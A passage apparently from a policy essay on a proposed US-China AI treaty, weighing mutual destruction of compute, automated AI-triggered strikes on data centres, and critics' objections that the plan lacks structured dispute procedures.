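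Mutual destruction would also set China back more than the United States. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have less than twice as much compute as China in 2040, but about ten times as much after the destruction. China would therefore be reluctant to use the threat, while an American government that wanted to regain its old lead would have a motive to find a violation.

As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a breach, without human approval. This would make the trigger automatic rather than discretionary, and the threat much more believable. However, it would conflict with Trump and Xi's November understanding about human involvement in military operations. Even a very low error rate could also lead to an attack by mistake. If the system checked 1,000 sites a day and gave one false alarm per million checks,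 the chance of a mistaken attack would be about 30 per cent each year.

Another option is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly, which would leave less compute to misuse if the treaty broke down. Kokotajlo would be happy with this plan but prefers the original one, because states can destroy chips but can't get rid of an algorithm once it has been discovered.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no rules for the steps between complaint and destruction. It argues that governments sign agreements to narrow the space for bargaining, whereas Plan A leaves that bargaining to the balance of power. It asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He added that openness with case-by-case bargaining is still much better than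 no deal.

The critic replied that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing. Governments would be accepting a definite danger to their economies to reduce an uncertain one, and a rival might use its power for reasons unrelated to AI. The critic also repeated a fair objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that no AI danger is as unmistakable as a missile launch.

Friedman adds that data centres which a rival can easily destroy give both sides a reason to strike early, especially during a false alarm. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions and outside settlement of disputes. The graduated clause takes much the same approach and could fill part of the gap in Plan A. But it wouldn't settle the dispute over the Chinese company's research, because nobody had broken into anything or passed a compute limit. The two governments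 would still have to agree whether the method was dangerous.
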